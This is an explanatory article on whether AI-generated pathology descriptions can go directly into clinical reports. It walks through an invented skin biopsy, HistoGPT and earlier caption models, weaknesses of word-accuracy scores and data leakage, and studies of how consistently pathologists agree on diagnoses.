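# Whether AI-written pathology descriptions can go directly into clinical reports

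## What a pathology report says and how AI text could enter it

In a pathology report, a pathologist, a doctor who identifies disease by studying cells and tissue, records what a specimen shows and names the disease. The report gives the definitive diagnosis of a cancer, and the patient's other doctors use it to plan treatment. Pathologists traditionally read glass slides through a microscope. Laboratories can now also scan a slide into a whole-slide image, a digital picture of the entire slide that often has billions of pixels. Vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text as input and produce text, can write descriptions of these scans. Hospitals therefore have to decide whether such text may go into a patient's report, and under what conditions.

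Pathology reports differ between hospitals, but according to the National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports*, a fact sheet for US patients, a typical one contains details that identify the patient and specimen, a gross description (what the specimen looks like to the naked eye), a microscopic description, a final diagnosis and sometimes a comments section.

### One skin biopsy, from tissue block to treatment

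An invented patient, a woman of 70, has a scaly red patch on her left forearm that has grown slowly for a year. Her dermatologist shaves off a thin piece of skin and sends it to the laboratory with a request form giving the site, the duration and the suspected diagnosis. *Tissue pathways for dermatopathology* (Husain, Holte and Hardwick, 2024), the UK Royal College of Pathologists' guideline on inflammatory and benign skin specimens, describes clinical information as integral to the diagnosis, because different skin diseases can look alike under the microscope.

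Laboratory staff measure the specimen and write the gross description. Formalin stabilises the cells, a machine replaces the water in the tissue with molten paraffin wax, and a technician sets the tissue in a wax block and cuts very thin slices from it. The technician sets small skin specimens on edge, so that each slice runs from the skin surface downwards. The slices are then stained with the routine dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Haematoxylin turns the genetic material in the cell nucleus blue-purple, and eosin turns the cell body and connective tissue pink to red. At first, the technician puts only a few slices from the block on slides, so a statement such as "no invasion" applies only to the tissue in those slices, not to the whole specimen.

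Squamous cell carcinoma in situ, also called Bowen disease or intraepidermal carcinoma, is a cancer still confined to the epidermis, the outer layer of skin. Under the microscope, the pathologist sees abnormal keratinocytes, the main cells of the epidermis, through its full thickness, but none has crossed the basement membrane into the dermis below. *Squamous cell carcinoma in situ / Bowen disease*, by Hamilton, Ray and Asadbeigi, lists the conditions that resemble it. In actinic keratosis, a precancerous change caused by sun damage, the abnormal cells do not fill the full thickness of the epidermis and tend to spare the hair follicles. In superficially invasive carcinoma, the tumour cells have broken through the basement membrane.

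Some of the abnormal cells in this biopsy are large and pale and lie singly or in small nests in the upper epidermis. This pattern, called pagetoid, can make squamous cell carcinoma in situ look like Paget disease or melanoma in situ, according to DermNet's *Squamous cell carcinoma in situ pathology*. Paget disease is a glandular cancer that spreads within the epidermis and would be rare on a forearm, and melanoma in situ is an early cancer of pigment cells. To settle the diagnosis, the pathologist orders further tests on the tissue, called ancillary tests. Here they are immunostains, which use antibodies to show whether cells contain a given protein. Squamous cell carcinoma in situ stains for CK5/6 and not for CK7, while Paget disease shows the reverse. SOX10, a marker of pigment cells, helps to rule out melanoma. The stains come back positive for CK5/6 and negative for CK7 and SOX10. When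 such tests take several more days, a pathologist may issue the report first and attach the results later as an addendum, as the American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Pathology Report* explains.

The pathologist then writes the diagnosis and signs. US federal laboratory rules, published online in the eCFR, require a qualified person to sign every tissue report, and an electronic signature needs the authorisation of the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis. The dermatologist reads the result and chooses a treatment. For a small, isolated lesion of this kind, Hamilton and colleagues list the options as surgical removal, scraping combined with an electric current, freezing, or a cream containing fluorouracil or imiquimod. They report that about 3 to 5% of these lesions become invasive. The patient may read the report as soon as her doctor does, since results often reach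 both of them at the same time.

### Why the description matters

The dermatologist acts on the diagnosis, and the microscopic description records the evidence for it. The description lists the features that led the pathologist to diagnose carcinoma in situ. According to the College of American Pathologists, the main US professional body for the specialty, pathologists also use it to document the special studies that excluded other diagnoses. A second pathologist who doubts the result can go back to the slide and check each statement, including whether the abnormality fills the epidermis, whether the follicle is involved, and what the stains showed.

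Pathologists always examine the slide, but they do not always write a microscopic description. The College accepts final reports without one, and many pathologists prefer them that way. Bernuetz surveyed pathologists and clinicians in *The role of gross and microscopic descriptions in pathology reports*. About 81% of pathologists rarely felt that a biopsy report should include a microscopic description, and most believed that clinicians rarely read one. Yet 91% of clinicians said they usually or always read it, and 87% said they usually or always understood it. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true figures may be lower. Even so, clinicians would read AI-generated descriptions, and some of them would never look at the slide.

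A report can also describe the tissue well and still give the wrong diagnosis. Lall and Haroon (2026), in *Inflammatory Dermatoses*, audited 43 reports on inflammatory skin disease from one English hospital. Every report adequately described the microscopic features needed to recognise the pattern of inflammation, but only 8 of the 43 request forms stated both what the lesion looked like and how long the patient had had it. After discussing the cases with dermatologists, the pathologists amended 6 of the 43 diagnoses. In one, a lesion first read as a dermatofibroma, a benign growth, became granuloma annulare, an inflammatory disease. The department had selected these cases for discussion, so the rate for ordinary biopsies is probably lower. But the information that changed the diagnosis was not on the slide, so a model given only the slide would not have it.

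### Free text and fixed fields

The forearm biopsy could produce two quite different documents. A free-text report uses ordinary sentences, with no fixed list of terms. An invented example:

> Skin, left forearm, shave biopsy: squamous cell carcinoma in situ, clear of the specimen edges.
>
> Microscopic description: The epidermis is thickened, with nuclei persisting in the surface scale. Enlarged keratinocytes with dark, irregular nuclei fill the whole depth of the epidermis in a disorderly arrangement. Some lie singly or in pale nests near the surface. The change extends into one hair follicle but does not breach the basement membrane. The cells stain for CK5/6 and not for CK7 or SOX10, which argues against Paget disease and melanoma in situ.

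A synoptic report consists of required fields, such as tumour type and margin status, each with a set of allowed answers. The same lesion, again invented:

| Field | Response |
|---|---|
| Specimen and procedure | Skin, left forearm, shave biopsy |
| Histologic type | Squamous cell carcinoma in situ |
| Dermal invasion | Not identified |
| Hair follicle involvement | Present |
| Margins | Uninvolved |
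| Immunostains | CK5/6 positive; CK7 negative; SOX10 negative |

The second version is synoptic because it pairs each field with an answer. The College of American Pathologists' *Definition of Synoptic Reporting* (2018) includes an example kidney cancer report that contains every required item in running prose, but the College rejects the report because it lacks these pairs. The College lets pathologists choose the wording of their answers, so a synoptic report is less restrictive than a controlled vocabulary, in which every description must be built from a fixed list of terms.

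Fixed fields make omissions harder. *Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports*, a study of Dutch reports on oesophageal and stomach cancers from 2012 to 2016, found that 97.0% of 1,311 synoptic reports were complete, compared with 56.4% of 1,148 narrative ones. A complete report can still contain wrong answers. The form also leaves out reasoning. For example, the table above gives the stain results but doesn't mention the pale nests that made the stains necessary.

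Much of pathology still falls outside the synoptic rules. The College of American Pathologists requires the synoptic format for surgery intended to remove an invasive cancer, and at least 90% of a laboratory's reports on these operations must comply (*Cancer protocols frequently asked questions*). The requirement does not cover small biopsies of in situ skin cancers, which are usually reported in a few lines of free text.

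### How a model turns a slide into words

Automated report writing began in radiology, where the images are far smaller. Ali, Shafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review on Integrated Deep Learning and Multiagent Vision-Language Frameworks* that a pathology slide requires attention to both individual cells and the layout of the whole tissue. A scan of 100,000 by 80,000 pixels holds 8 billion pixels, too many for a model to process as one image, so software cuts it into small squares called patches. At a common patch size of 224 by 224 pixels, that scan yields about 159,000 patches. Models that describe one patch at a time can miss most of the tissue and any fact that depends on the whole, such as the thickness of a tumour.

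HistoGPT, a model for skin pathology, is an example of how the remaining steps fit together. Tran, Schmidle and colleagues (2025) trained it on 15,129 whole-slide images from 6,705 patients in Munich, paired with specialists' reports (*Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT*). A patch encoder, a neural network already trained on tens of thousands of slides, converts each patch into image features, a list of numbers that represents its visual content, so patches that look alike receive similar numbers. A second network condenses the features from all the patches on all of a patient's slides into a compact summary. The researchers trained this network to predict the patient's diagnosis from the slides as a whole, so nobody had to mark which patches contained the disease.

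The writing falls to a text decoder, a language model that had already learned from 15 million biomedical articles. It works with a vocabulary of 42,384 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far and the image features, and selects one. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

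P(report | slide) = P(w₁ | slide) × P(w₂ | w₁, slide) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, slide)

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order. The image enters through cross-attention, a set of added layers that let the decoder give more weight to some image features than to others as it picks each token. These layers were the only part that Tran and colleagues trained from scratch; they kept the weights of the pre-trained parts fixed so that the model would not lose what it had learned.

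The decoder has no list of approved statements, so it can describe an unusual finding in words that no form includes. However, no step compares the finished sentence with the slide. The decoder selects tokens because they are probable, and that probability depends partly on the image and partly on patterns in the training reports. When a slide showed features of more than one disease, HistoGPT tended to name the one that appeared most often in its training data.

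The report also depends on chance, because the model samples each token from the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, and the first few words largely determine the report's outline. To counter this, Tran and colleagues generated several reports for the same case and had GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, merge them. One of their cases was a mole that also had features of seborrheic keratosis, a common harmless growth. The first report missed the mole, and only 1 of 10 further attempts mentioned it. Someone who saw only the first report would not have known that another might mention the mole.

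### Three ways into the report

Generated text could reach a patient's report by three routes, which differ in how much a pathologist checks.

Direct entry means that the text reaches the report without a pathologist checking each statement against the slide. A pathologist could still examine the forearm biopsy, type "squamous cell carcinoma in situ", let the software add the microscopic description and sign the report. The signature would cover every sentence, although the pathologist had verified only the diagnosis. Laboratories and regulators have their own conditions for such use, but the safety problem exists under any rules because a false statement that the cells do not breach the basement membrane would read exactly like a true one.

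A draft for sign-out is text that a pathologist checks, edits and signs before it becomes the report. Tran and colleagues propose using HistoGPT's output as a first draft. They argue that an experienced pathologist may recognise a basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, in seconds and then spend longer dictating the findings. In the mode they recommend, the pathologist supplies the diagnosis and the model writes the rest. This suits the aim of saving time, but it reverses the usual order, in which the findings come before the diagnosis. A description that the model wrote after receiving the diagnosis is weak evidence for it, and a wrong diagnosis could lead the model to describe findings that fit the error.

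The remaining route is to fill fixed fields. Software can extract key terms from a generated report and place them in a template, or a user can give the model the start of a sentence, such as "The tumor thickness is", and use the completion as the answer. Short answers are quick to check, and a field can offer "cannot be determined" as a choice. But a fixed field can still contain a wrong answer, and a single wrong field can change treatment. In a Dutch evaluation of HistoGPT, the model sometimes labelled a basal cell carcinoma superficial when it was solid, and Dutch regional guidelines recommend non-invasive treatment for superficial tumours. In 185 cases from another German hospital, 43% of the model's tumour-free results for surgical margins were correct. The researchers had not trained it specifically for that task, so the figure is a poor guide to what a dedicated tool could do.

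Whether AI-written descriptions can go directly into clinical reports may therefore depend on the route. A further question is what a system would need to gather evidence without a fixed list of things to say, choosing where to look, what to record and which tests to order until a diagnosis is justified. Four difficulties affect both questions. The first is the size of the vocabulary. Researchers who built captions from a fixed list of terms in a 2022 skin cancer study judged the results unfit for clinical reports, and real reports use a far larger vocabulary. Second, labels are ambiguous. The forearm lesion has at least three accepted names, and Hamilton and colleagues note that one form of actinic keratosis can be indistinguishable from it under the microscope. Third, boundaries can be arbitrary. Dysplasia, the abnormal cell growth that can precede cancer, varies continuously, but a report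 has to put it on one side of a line. The fourth difficulty is safety, because a fluent sentence about something absent from the slide can send a patient to the wrong treatment before anyone looks at the tissue again.

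## A caption experiment with a fixed vocabulary

The doubt about putting generated text into clinical reports comes from a small experiment on the disease in the forearm biopsy. In *Towards Highly Expressive Machine Learning Models of Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer*, Thomas, Lefevre and colleagues (2022) trained a model to describe patches of intraepidermal carcinoma, another name for squamous cell carcinoma in situ. Every description followed one template and used terms from a short list. The researchers concluded that the method was better suited to interpretability than to clinical reports.

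On his website, Thomas describes a doctorate at the University of Queensland on interpretability, which means letting people see what a model has learned and why it produces a given output. In 2021 he and the same co-authors published a network that classified images of the three most common skin cancers with 93.6 to 97.9% accuracy and, in the process, labelled 12 kinds of tissue, such as hair follicles and inflammation. In a separate study they scored patches of basal cell carcinoma on several concepts. In 2022 they wanted a model to express its findings in the words that pathologists use.

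### The images and the template

Thomas and colleagues cut 8,490 patches from 168 whole-slide images, about 51 per slide, and let neighbouring patches overlap by two thirds. They added a mirror image of every patch, which doubled the set to 16,980 images. Mirroring is an easy way to get more training images because skin under the microscope looks equally natural either way round. But mirrored patches add no new tissue and overlapping patches add little, so the variety of the material depends on the 168 slides and is less than one would expect from 16,980 images.

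Each caption had three sentences. The template covered the keratin (the dead outermost layer of the skin), the epidermis and the dermis, and it offered a fixed set of choices for each:

| Part of the caption | Choices | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| Modifiers | Any combination of four optional terms | 16 |
| Keratin | One of five terms | 5 |
| Epidermis | One of five grades | 5 |
| Dermis | One of five terms | 5 |

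A caption can include or omit each of the four modifiers, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The 19 terms can therefore produce 16 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 2,000 different contents.

The captions cannot all be unique in content, although Thomas and colleagues call them "unique natural language descriptions". There are 8,490 patches and at most 2,000 different contents, so at least 6,490 captions must repeat the content of an earlier caption. The number is probably higher, since some combinations of findings are rare in real tissue.

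Specifying one of 2,000 possible caption contents takes about 11 yes-or-no answers (log₂ 2,000 ≈ 10.97). A form with four tick boxes and three multiple-choice questions could record the same information. The captions are such a form, filled in and written out as sentences, like the kidney cancer report in the College of American Pathologists' example.

The captions' prose can mislead a reader about what the model looked for. When a pathologist's free-text description doesn't mention a feature, a clinician may assume the pathologist saw nothing remarkable there. But a templated caption may omit a feature because the template had no term for it. The template also had no place for reasoning, like the synoptic version of the forearm report. Because the images all came from one disease, the model never had to tell it apart from conditions that resemble it.

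### How the model turned a patch into a caption

The system has two parts. The first is a VQ-GAN (vector-quantised generative adversarial network), which learns to compress an image into a list of codes and rebuild the image from them. An encoder network divides a patch of 256 by 256 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid and produces a list of numbers, z, for each of the 256 positions. Each position corresponds roughly to a 16 by 16 pixel square.

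The VQ-GAN then compares each of these lists with a codebook, a set of standard lists that it has learned during training, and keeps only the number of the closest entry:

cᵢ = argminₖ ‖zᵢ − eₖ‖

Here zᵢ is the encoder's output at position i, eₖ is entry k in the codebook, and cᵢ is the code for that position. This step reduces a colour patch of this size from 196,608 numbers to 256 codes. A decoder network rebuilds the patch from the codes. During training, one penalty grows with the difference between the rebuilt patch and the original. Another network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish rebuilt patches from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic texture.

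The second part is a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It translates the sequence of 256 image codes into text, which it writes one token at a time, as HistoGPT does. Its vocabulary has 250 tokens, and HistoGPT's is about 170 times as large.

This design makes images easy to combine with text because both become sequences of discrete units, but the image codes smooth out the cell detail that shows dysplasia. A pathologist grades dysplasia by the size, colour and outline of the nuclei and by how far up the epidermis the abnormal cells reach. The VQ-GAN is trained to rebuild patches that look real, so a plausible nucleus can score almost as well as the actual one. The transformer receives only the codes, so it cannot recover the lost detail.

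### What 92% word accuracy measures

Thomas and colleagues scored the captions by word accuracy, the share of words that match the reference caption. The model reached 96% on the training images, 93% on the validation images (used for tuning), and 92% on the test images.

A 14-word caption in which only the dysplasia grade is wrong has a word accuracy of 13/14, or 93%, slightly better than the model's average on the test images. But the grade is the most important word, because full-thickness abnormality separates squamous cell carcinoma in situ from actinic keratosis. A dermatologist who relied only on the wrong grade could mistake a cancer for a precancerous change.

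At 92% word accuracy, a 14-word caption has on average 1.12 wrong words. The share of captions that are entirely correct depends on how those errors are distributed. If every flawed caption had four wrong words, 72% of captions would be entirely correct. If each word had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, the share would be 0.92¹⁴, or 31%. If nearly every caption had one wrong word, almost none would be entirely correct.

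The template further inflates the accuracy figure. Its fixed wording is the same in every caption, so a model that had learned the template and ignored the image would get those words right. If half of the 14 words are fixed, all 1.12 errors fall on the other seven, and accuracy on the words that carry information drops to 84%. If the scoring compares captions position by position, one missing modifier shifts every later word by a place and turns most of them into mismatches, which could lower the score far more than a wrong grade would.

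Three of the six test captions that Thomas and colleagues show beside their patches give the wrong epidermis grade. The six were picked by hand, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that wrong grades, the most serious one-word mistake, were a real problem. The accuracy for each of the seven choices and the share of captions with all seven right would have been more useful scores.

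The reference captions are uncertain too. The paper does not identify who wrote them and reports no second reader. Pathologists often disagree about grades of dysplasia, so another pathologist might have agreed with the model on some answers counted as errors. Some of its correct answers may also reflect one reader's habits.

### Whether the test patches were new to the model

The 92% also depends on how the researchers divided the images. They aimed to use 64% for training, 18% for validation and 18% for testing, but the paper does not specify whether they assigned whole slides or individual patches.

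This matters especially because the patches overlap. If the researchers had assigned patches at random, a typical test patch would have shared two thirds of its tissue with the neighbour on each side. Each neighbour would have had a 64% chance of being in the training set, so the chance of at least one being there would have been 1 − 0.36², or 87%. The test would then have largely measured whether the model had memorised tissue from the training set, a problem called data leakage.

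The set sizes, however, make a split by slide more likely than a random split of images. A random 64% of the 16,980 images would be about 10,870, and chance would rarely change that by more than a couple of hundred, but the training set has 11,588 images, or 68%. The validation and test sets also differ in size, although each was meant to have 18%. Assigning whole slides can produce such uneven numbers because some slides yield many more patches than others. Even with a split by slide, two slides from the same patient could have ended up in different sets.

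Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019), in *AI slipping on tiles*, measured how much a split by patch can inflate results. They trained the same kind of model on breast tumour images from 82 patients, first dividing the images between training and test sets at random, then keeping each patient's images in the same set. With eight tumour subtypes, test accuracy was 94% with the random split and 64% with the split by patient. With two classes, benign and malignant, it fell from 99% to 92%. For recognising which healthy organ a patch came from, the split made almost no difference. Leakage inflated accuracy most where the classes were hard to tell apart, as neighbouring grades of dysplasia are.

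Later and larger projects have made the same mistake. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, traced patient identifiers through the public datasets used to train and test vision-language models on whole slides. In one widely used benchmark, 83.1% of the test patients also appeared in the benchmark's own training set. They also ran a published model on a different test set, which mixed patients from the model's training data with new ones. The model scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on the patients it had already seen. It did better on those patients in all four comparisons, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the groups of new patients were small, with as few as 14 questions in one comparison.

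Keeping training and test patients separate is still not enough to predict how a model will do in another hospital. In another dataset that Zhang, Kang and colleagues audited, no patient appeared in both training and test data, but every test patient came from an institution that had also supplied training slides. Laboratories differ in their stains and scanners, and a model can learn to use those differences as clues. A hospital that wanted to rely on the 2022 model would need results from its own slides, however the researchers split the data.

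### The errors and the verdict

In addition to the grade mismatches, the model sometimes added a modifier that the reference caption lacked or dropped one that it contained. An added modifier may be a hallucination, meaning that the slide does not support it, or a finding that the caption's writer left out. Word accuracy does not distinguish between the two, so someone has to look at the patch again to tell them apart.

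In other cases a patch showed two findings in the same layer, but the template allowed only one term for that layer. The caption writer chose one finding and the model chose the other, so the scoring counted the model's choice as an error even though both findings were present. A better model would not fix this, because the template would still allow only one of the two findings.

Some mismatched terms were synonyms of the reference terms and would make no difference to a clinician. Word accuracy penalises these synonyms about as heavily as a wrong grade, and it can both overstate and understate the quality of the same set of captions.

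The researchers judged the approach more useful for interpretability than for a clinical report, which seems right. Someone who wants to know what a model has learned can compare its captions with the patches, and a systematic mistake about dysplasia is informative because it shows which features the image codes lose. In a patient's report, the same mistake is a false statement about the patient's skin. An interpretability tool can also work with a narrow vocabulary if the terms are well chosen, whereas a report has to describe whatever the specimen contains.

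The model also described individual patches, whereas a report describes the whole lesion. With about 51 patches per slide, each slide would have about 51 captions, probably with some differences in grade. The pathologist reading the forearm biopsy would need one statement about the whole specimen. Reporting the worst grade would exaggerate the disease if the model graded a single patch too high, and reporting the most common grade could hide a small area of severe change.

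Thomas and colleagues left open-ended evidence gathering as an unsolved problem. In their experiment, the researchers had already made almost every decision that evidence gathering involves. The model received one patch at a time, so it did not choose where to look, and the template determined what it could record. It could not order further stains, and the diagnosis was not in doubt, so there was no reason to order any. The pathologist in the forearm case made all of these decisions.

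### Earlier and parallel caption systems

The problem with word scores was already visible in *MDNet* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2017), which describes a system that wrote short reports on bladder tissue. A pathologist described five features of the cells in each of 1,000 images, taken from the slides of 32 patients: variation in the nuclei, crowding, orientation, cell division and the prominence of nucleoli, which are small dark bodies inside the nucleus. The pathologist then gave one of four conclusions: normal, low-grade, high-grade or insufficient information. The last option let the system decline to answer.

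An image network extracted visual features, and a language network wrote one sentence about each cell feature, with a signal selecting which feature to describe. The system could vary its wording but had a fixed list of topics. Four doctors who were not bladder specialists reworded each of the pathologist's descriptions, so every image had five reference reports. The rewordings helped account for synonyms but added no independent opinion, because all four doctors worked from the same pathologist's description.

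The test set had 200 images from six patients who were not in the training data. Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared seven versions of their system and a standard captioning model. BLEU-1, which measures how many of the generated words also occur in the reference reports, ranged from 90.1 to 91.2 across all seven, while the accuracy of the conclusion ranged from 71.6% to 78.4%. The version with the least accurate conclusions had a BLEU-1 score of 90.4, slightly higher than that of a version whose conclusions were nearly three percentage points more accurate. The researchers explained that they added the conclusion score because any standard language model could learn the regular structure of the reports. The word accuracy in the 2022 skin study has the same weakness.

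In *TandemNet*, the same laboratory (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the bladder data to train a model that could take an existing report as an optional input when it classified an image. By 2019 the group had moved from selected images to entire slides. *Pathologist-level interpretable whole-slide cancer diagnosis with deep learning* (Zhang, Chen, McGough and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that first marked the suspicious tissue on a slide, then selected regions, classified them and wrote a report on each. A final network combined the image features of the regions into one diagnosis for the slide. On bladder cancer slides, the system matched the diagnostic performance of 17 pathologists. This result is better evidence for the system's diagnoses than for its written reports, because the final network used the image features, not the text.

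*Inference of Captions from Histopathological Patches* (Tsuneki and Kanavati, 2022) used real report text instead of a template. The researchers collected 991 slides of stomach cancer biopsies, each from a different patient at one Tokyo hospital, and cut them into 262,777 patches. The captions came from the hospital's existing diagnostic reports, which two pathologists translated from Japanese. The researchers counted a vocabulary of 277 words, while *GNN-ViTCap* (2025), which used the same data, gives 344. Either way, the vocabulary was tiny, because every case was the same broad type of cancer and similar cases often had identical text.

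The model read all the patches from a slide together and wrote one caption for the set, which avoids the problem of 51 captions for one lesion. But people had first marked the cancerous areas, and most of the patches came from those areas, so the model still did not have to find the disease.

The best version reached an average BLEU-4 score of 0.324 on 198 test cases. BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of up to four words, which makes it stricter than BLEU-1. The standard deviation was 0.354, larger than the average, and some captions scored below 0.1, which Tsuneki and Kanavati regard as almost useless. The stomach model often got words from the name of the cancer subtype right, but most of its mistakes were in the description of the tissue. This is a bad sign for the plan to have HistoGPT write the description after a pathologist supplies the diagnosis. Like the skin researchers, Tsuneki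 and Kanavati judged their system far from good enough for clinical use, although they expected larger and more varied data to help.

The score on the stomach data rose quickly. *What a Whole Slide Image Can Tell?* (2023) reports a BLEU-4 of 55.8%, about 70% higher than the next best method. Most of the gain over a simpler version of the same model, from 48.8% to 55.1%, came from a token that guides the text according to the tumour's subtype. Since similar cases in this dataset often share the same text, a model that identifies the subtype can reproduce much of the caption from memorised text. The higher score may therefore reflect better classification more than better description of the individual slide.

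### The move to whole slides and free text

By 2024, researchers had built systems such as HistGen, which generates free-text reports from whole slides. HistoGPT does this for skin disease, and *PolyPath* (2025) describes a system that writes the text for one part of a specimen from several slides at once. The newer systems no longer need someone to mark the cancer first. But according to *RANGER* (2026), a slide contains a lot of tissue that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a model has to condense thousands of patches without losing the few that matter.

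A fixed list can also consist of whole reports. In *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (Halici, Cebeci and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote freely, and the system then compared its text with a collection of reports written by people. If a stored report was similar enough, the system used it in place of the generated text. The stored reports are fluent, but they describe other specimens. Two reports that differ only in the grade of dysplasia are nearly identical as text, so the swap could replace a correct grade with a wrong one.

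Other researchers have tackled synonyms in the training text. For *WILSON* (2026), which writes diagnostic text for a whole patient, they used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each existing report into three captions with the same content but different wording. They told the model to include only findings a pathologist could see on a routinely stained slide and to keep negative findings such as "no dysplasia". A model trained on these captions can learn that several phrases describe one appearance. But all three captions come from the same report, so a mistake in the report appears three times in the training data.

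## How consistently people use the words

Researchers train and test a caption model on descriptions that people wrote, so if pathologists use a word inconsistently, the model learns the inconsistency and the test labels contain it too. Researchers measure the problem by having several pathologists assess the same slides independently and comparing their answers.

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure, but two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

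κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two pathologists sort 100 lesions into actinic keratosis and carcinoma in situ. They agree on 80, and each uses both labels half the time. By chance, both would choose keratosis in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both would choose carcinoma in situ in another 25%, so pₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two readers, and weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

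Kappa can mislead when nearly every case gets the same label. *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six-Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* (2025), a study of dysplasia in the mouth, reported 91% agreement between observers on hyperchromatism (unusually dark nuclei) but a kappa of only 0.33. If two observers each record a feature in 93% of cases, they would agree on 87% of cases by chance alone, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of just 0.31. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.94 for hyperchromatism. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the percentage agreement and the proportion of cases given each label.

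### Breast biopsies and moles

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, recruited 115 pathologists from eight US states. Each read 60 of 240 biopsies, one slide per case, which gave 6,900 readings. A panel of three breast specialists had set the reference diagnoses, first working alone and then in discussion. The pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ, which is cancer confined to the milk ducts. For atypia, abnormal growth that falls short of cancer, it was 48%, with 35% of readings too mild by the panel's standard and 17% too severe.

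The study's 75.3% figure measures consistency with a panel and is a poor guide to how many women receive a wrong diagnosis. Clinical Lab Products' *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* recounts that the study upset many pathologists because it seemed to suggest that nearly a quarter of their readings might be wrong. That interpretation is too harsh, partly because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4 to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. The participants also could not order stains or ask a colleague, and the researchers gave them no shared definitions. The reference diagnoses were uncertain too, since the three specialists had agreed unanimously on only 75% of the cases before their discussion. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict patients' outcomes better than the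 participants' do.

Agreement was lower still on melanocytic lesions, growths of pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, had 187 pathologists read 240 skin biopsies, with 36 to 39 people reading each slide. The pathologists chose from 56 diagnostic terms, which the researchers grouped into five classes by the treatment each would call for. Each slide received an average of 10 different terms, and one received 18 from 36 pathologists.

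| Class | Example | Readings that matched the expert panel | Same pathologist gave the same class again |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | Melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

The middle column groups readings by the panel's diagnosis, and the last groups them by the pathologist's own first diagnosis. The two readings were at least eight months apart, and the pathologists did not know the slides were the same. Average kappa was 0.42 between pathologists and 0.57 between the same pathologist's two readings. The researchers estimated that in ordinary practice, where about 83% of such biopsies are class I, a panel would confirm 82.8% of all diagnoses but 26% of class II diagnoses.

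A newer German study, *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), avoided the artificial case mix by collecting 792 consecutive lesions suspected of melanoma at eight university hospitals. Eight experts then assessed the scans. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, where the experts were unanimous in only 10 of 73 cases. One expert put 4.7% of the 792 lesions in that category and another put 18.6%. A model trained on the second expert's labels would learn to diagnose non-invasive melanoma about four times as often as a model trained on the first's.

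The meaning of the words also changes over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-read lesions diagnosed 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnoses. They classified about a third of the lesions once called atypical or dysplastic moles as melanomas. A model trained on an archive that spans decades would learn both the old usage and the new one, with nothing to tell them apart.

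### Actinic keratosis, Bowen disease and grades of dysplasia

For lesions like the one on the forearm, the studies are smaller and the agreement is no better. Healio's *Lack of consensus among Mohs surgeons diagnosing in situ carcinoma* (2023) describes a survey of Mohs surgeons, who remove skin cancers and examine the tissue themselves during the operation. Sixty-seven respondents tried to distinguish actinic keratosis from squamous cell carcinoma in situ in 17 digital cases. Kappa was 0.26 overall, 0.34 for actinic keratosis and 0.37 for carcinoma in situ. Ratings of the in situ cases matched the original diagnosis 61.9% of the time. The sample of cases was small. The surgeons also judged frozen sections, which show less cell detail than the paraffin sections in an ordinary biopsy report, so the result probably understates what dermatopathologists would achieve on good slides.

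Other evidence also suggests that squamous cell carcinoma is hard to distinguish from actinic keratosis. In *Agreement between histological diagnosis of skin lesions by histopathologists and a dermato-histopathologist*, a skin specialist re-read 407 slides from an Australian region and confirmed more than 90% of the basal cell carcinomas, melanomas and common moles, but only 72.6% of the squamous cell carcinomas, partly because of confusion with actinic keratosis. Seeing the lesion on the patient may not resolve the confusion. In *Agreement on the clinical diagnosis and management of cutaneous squamous neoplasms*, Terushkin, Braga and colleagues report that when nine dermatologists judged images of actinic keratoses and early squamous cell carcinomas, their agreement with the pathological diagnosis gave a kappa of 0.10.

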